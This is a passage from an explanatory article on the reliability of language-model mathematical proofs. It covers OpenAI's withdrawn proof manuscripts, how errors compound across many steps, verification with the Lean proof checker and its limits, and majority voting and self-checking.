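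The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, which cites Retraction Watch for the withdrawals, adds that OpenAI revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but specialists had barely begun to read the rest. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times.

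If even a few dozen of the proofs are sound and new, it is hard to maintain that language models only imitate solutions from their training data, because those data contained no solutions to these problems. This argument works only if the problems really were open. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. On the website that listed the problems, "open" meant only that the site's owner didn't know of a solution.

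### A hundred steps at 99%

A model can be very good at mathematics and still seldom produce a long argument without a mistake. Suppose that each step is correct with a probability of 99%, whatever happens in the other steps. The probability that all n steps are correct is 0.99ⁿ:

- 10 steps: 90%
- 100 steps: 37%
- 500 steps: 0.7%

A model that gets 99% of individual steps right would make at least one mistake in nearly two out of three 100-step arguments. In strict logic, one invalid step leaves the conclusion unproved, even if the conclusion is true. To get 95% of 100-step arguments right, the model could make only about one mistake in every 2,000 steps.

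Real mistakes aren't independent like this. A model that had learned a false rule for multiplying out brackets would go wrong in every argument that used the rule and might do well in the rest. In an extreme case, it could get every step wrong in one argument out of a hundred and every step right in the others. Its accuracy per step would still be 99%, but 99% of its arguments would be flawless. A model may also go back and correct a mistake. The 37% figure is therefore not a forecast for any actual model, and actual performance depends a lot on whether something catches the errors.

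*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a procedure that checks each step before the model goes on to the next. If a step fails, the model retries only that step. In the paper's example of a 100-step task, the check rejects half of all attempts, the model has up to 12 attempts at each step, and no more than 1 in 5,000 accepted steps is wrong. The whole argument is then correct with a probability above 95.6% and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average.

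Allowing more attempts makes the model less likely to get stuck, but it doesn't make the accepted steps more reliable. If 1 in 5,000 accepted steps is wrong with a limit of 12 attempts, the same fraction is wrong with a limit of 1,000. Reliability depends on how well the check separates good steps from bad ones. For the model that gets 99% of its steps right, a check that caught 90% of the bad steps and rejected no good ones would raise the chance of a flawless 100-step argument from 37% to about 90%. If the check caught only half of the bad steps, the chance would be about 60%.

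### Checking proofs with Lean

A proof checker is about the strictest check there is. OpenAI used one called Lean, a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and their proofs. A fairly small program accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from definitions, axioms or earlier results. Lean accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 because it can work out 2 + 2 from the definition of addition, but it rejects any attempt to prove 2 + 2 = 5 from the usual definitions, regardless of how much confidence the network assigned to it.

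Checking proofs with Lean removes the problem of accumulated error. Unless the checker has a bug, a 100-step proof that passes contains no invalid step, no matter how many failed attempts the network made first. But Lean doesn't change what the network believes. If a network believed that 2 + 2 = 5, Lean would reject any proof of it, but the network could still give that answer to a user when Lean wasn't checking. Developers can change the network by using Lean's results as rewards in training, but the answers it gave without Lean would still not be guaranteed correct.

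Lean also doesn't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Its natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and its subtraction on them gives 0 whenever the true result would be negative, so one can prove in Lean that 2 − 3 = 0. The proof is valid, but the minus sign stands for a slightly different operation, just as the plus sign might for a network whose sums are always one too high. A reader who took it for ordinary subtraction would form a false belief.

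Assumptions that can never all be true are a worse problem, because a contradiction implies everything. For example, Lean will accept a proof that if some number is both greater than 3 and less than 2, then 2 + 2 = 5. The conflict is obvious here, but a long theorem might contain two assumptions whose conflict is hard to see. Someone still has to read the definitions and the statement, though this is usually much less work than reading the proof.

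Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's collection had a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Mathematicians still have to judge whether those results are new or important, because Lean can't check that. For the other 58%, they have to check the reasoning too.

Everyday arguments must be translated from English into logic before a theorem prover can check them. The system in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* uses a language model to translate each argument and a theorem prover called Prover9 to check whether it is valid. Prover9 has no information about cars or mice, so whether a conclusion is believable doesn't affect its result. But if the language model turned "everything with an engine needs oil" into "everything that needs oil has an engine", Prover9 would correctly approve the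 translated argument, which would be different from the original.

### Calculators, votes and second looks

A calculator is reliable in the same limited way. It would prevent many of the carrying errors that models make with long numbers, but it would not have helped with Oliver's kiwis. The model correctly subtracted five from 88 to get 83, but the problem did not call for that subtraction.

Asking a model the same question several times is cheap and needs no other tool. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is:

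1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

A model that is right 10% of the time has about a 97% chance of being right at least once in 32 independent attempts. This is very useful with a proof checker such as Lean, which can identify any correct proof among them. A user without a checker has 32 answers and doesn't know which to trust.

A model may also repeat the same mistake across attempts. Liu and colleagues gave eight models 32 attempts at each of many sums in bases seven and ten. Some models with similar accuracy on the first attempt differed greatly in how many sums they got right at least once. This could be because some models keep making the same mistakes while others vary theirs.

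A common way to choose among a model's answers to the same question is to take the most frequent one. Suppose there are two possible answers and each independent attempt is right 60% of the time. The majority of five attempts is then right 68% of the time. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 32%. Voting tends to remove random errors and reinforce those that recur across attempts. Poddar and colleagues took a majority vote of up to ten answers in two of their three sampling settings, and 12 of their 14 models still did better when logic agreed with belief.

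Asking a model to check its own work is unlikely to help when a conclusion is believable. The syllogism tests already measured checking, because the models had to say whether a finished argument was valid. A model that approves the argument about cars when a researcher presents it will probably approve it in its own work too.

Self-checking is more likely to work if the model uses a different method the second time. The small reasoning model that added 66 and 50 in base seven also added them directly, column by column, and got 146 again. A slip in converting the numbers would probably not have produced the same wrong answer as a slip in carrying. But both methods used the same weights, so a false belief about a sum that both needed could have produced the same wrong answer twice.
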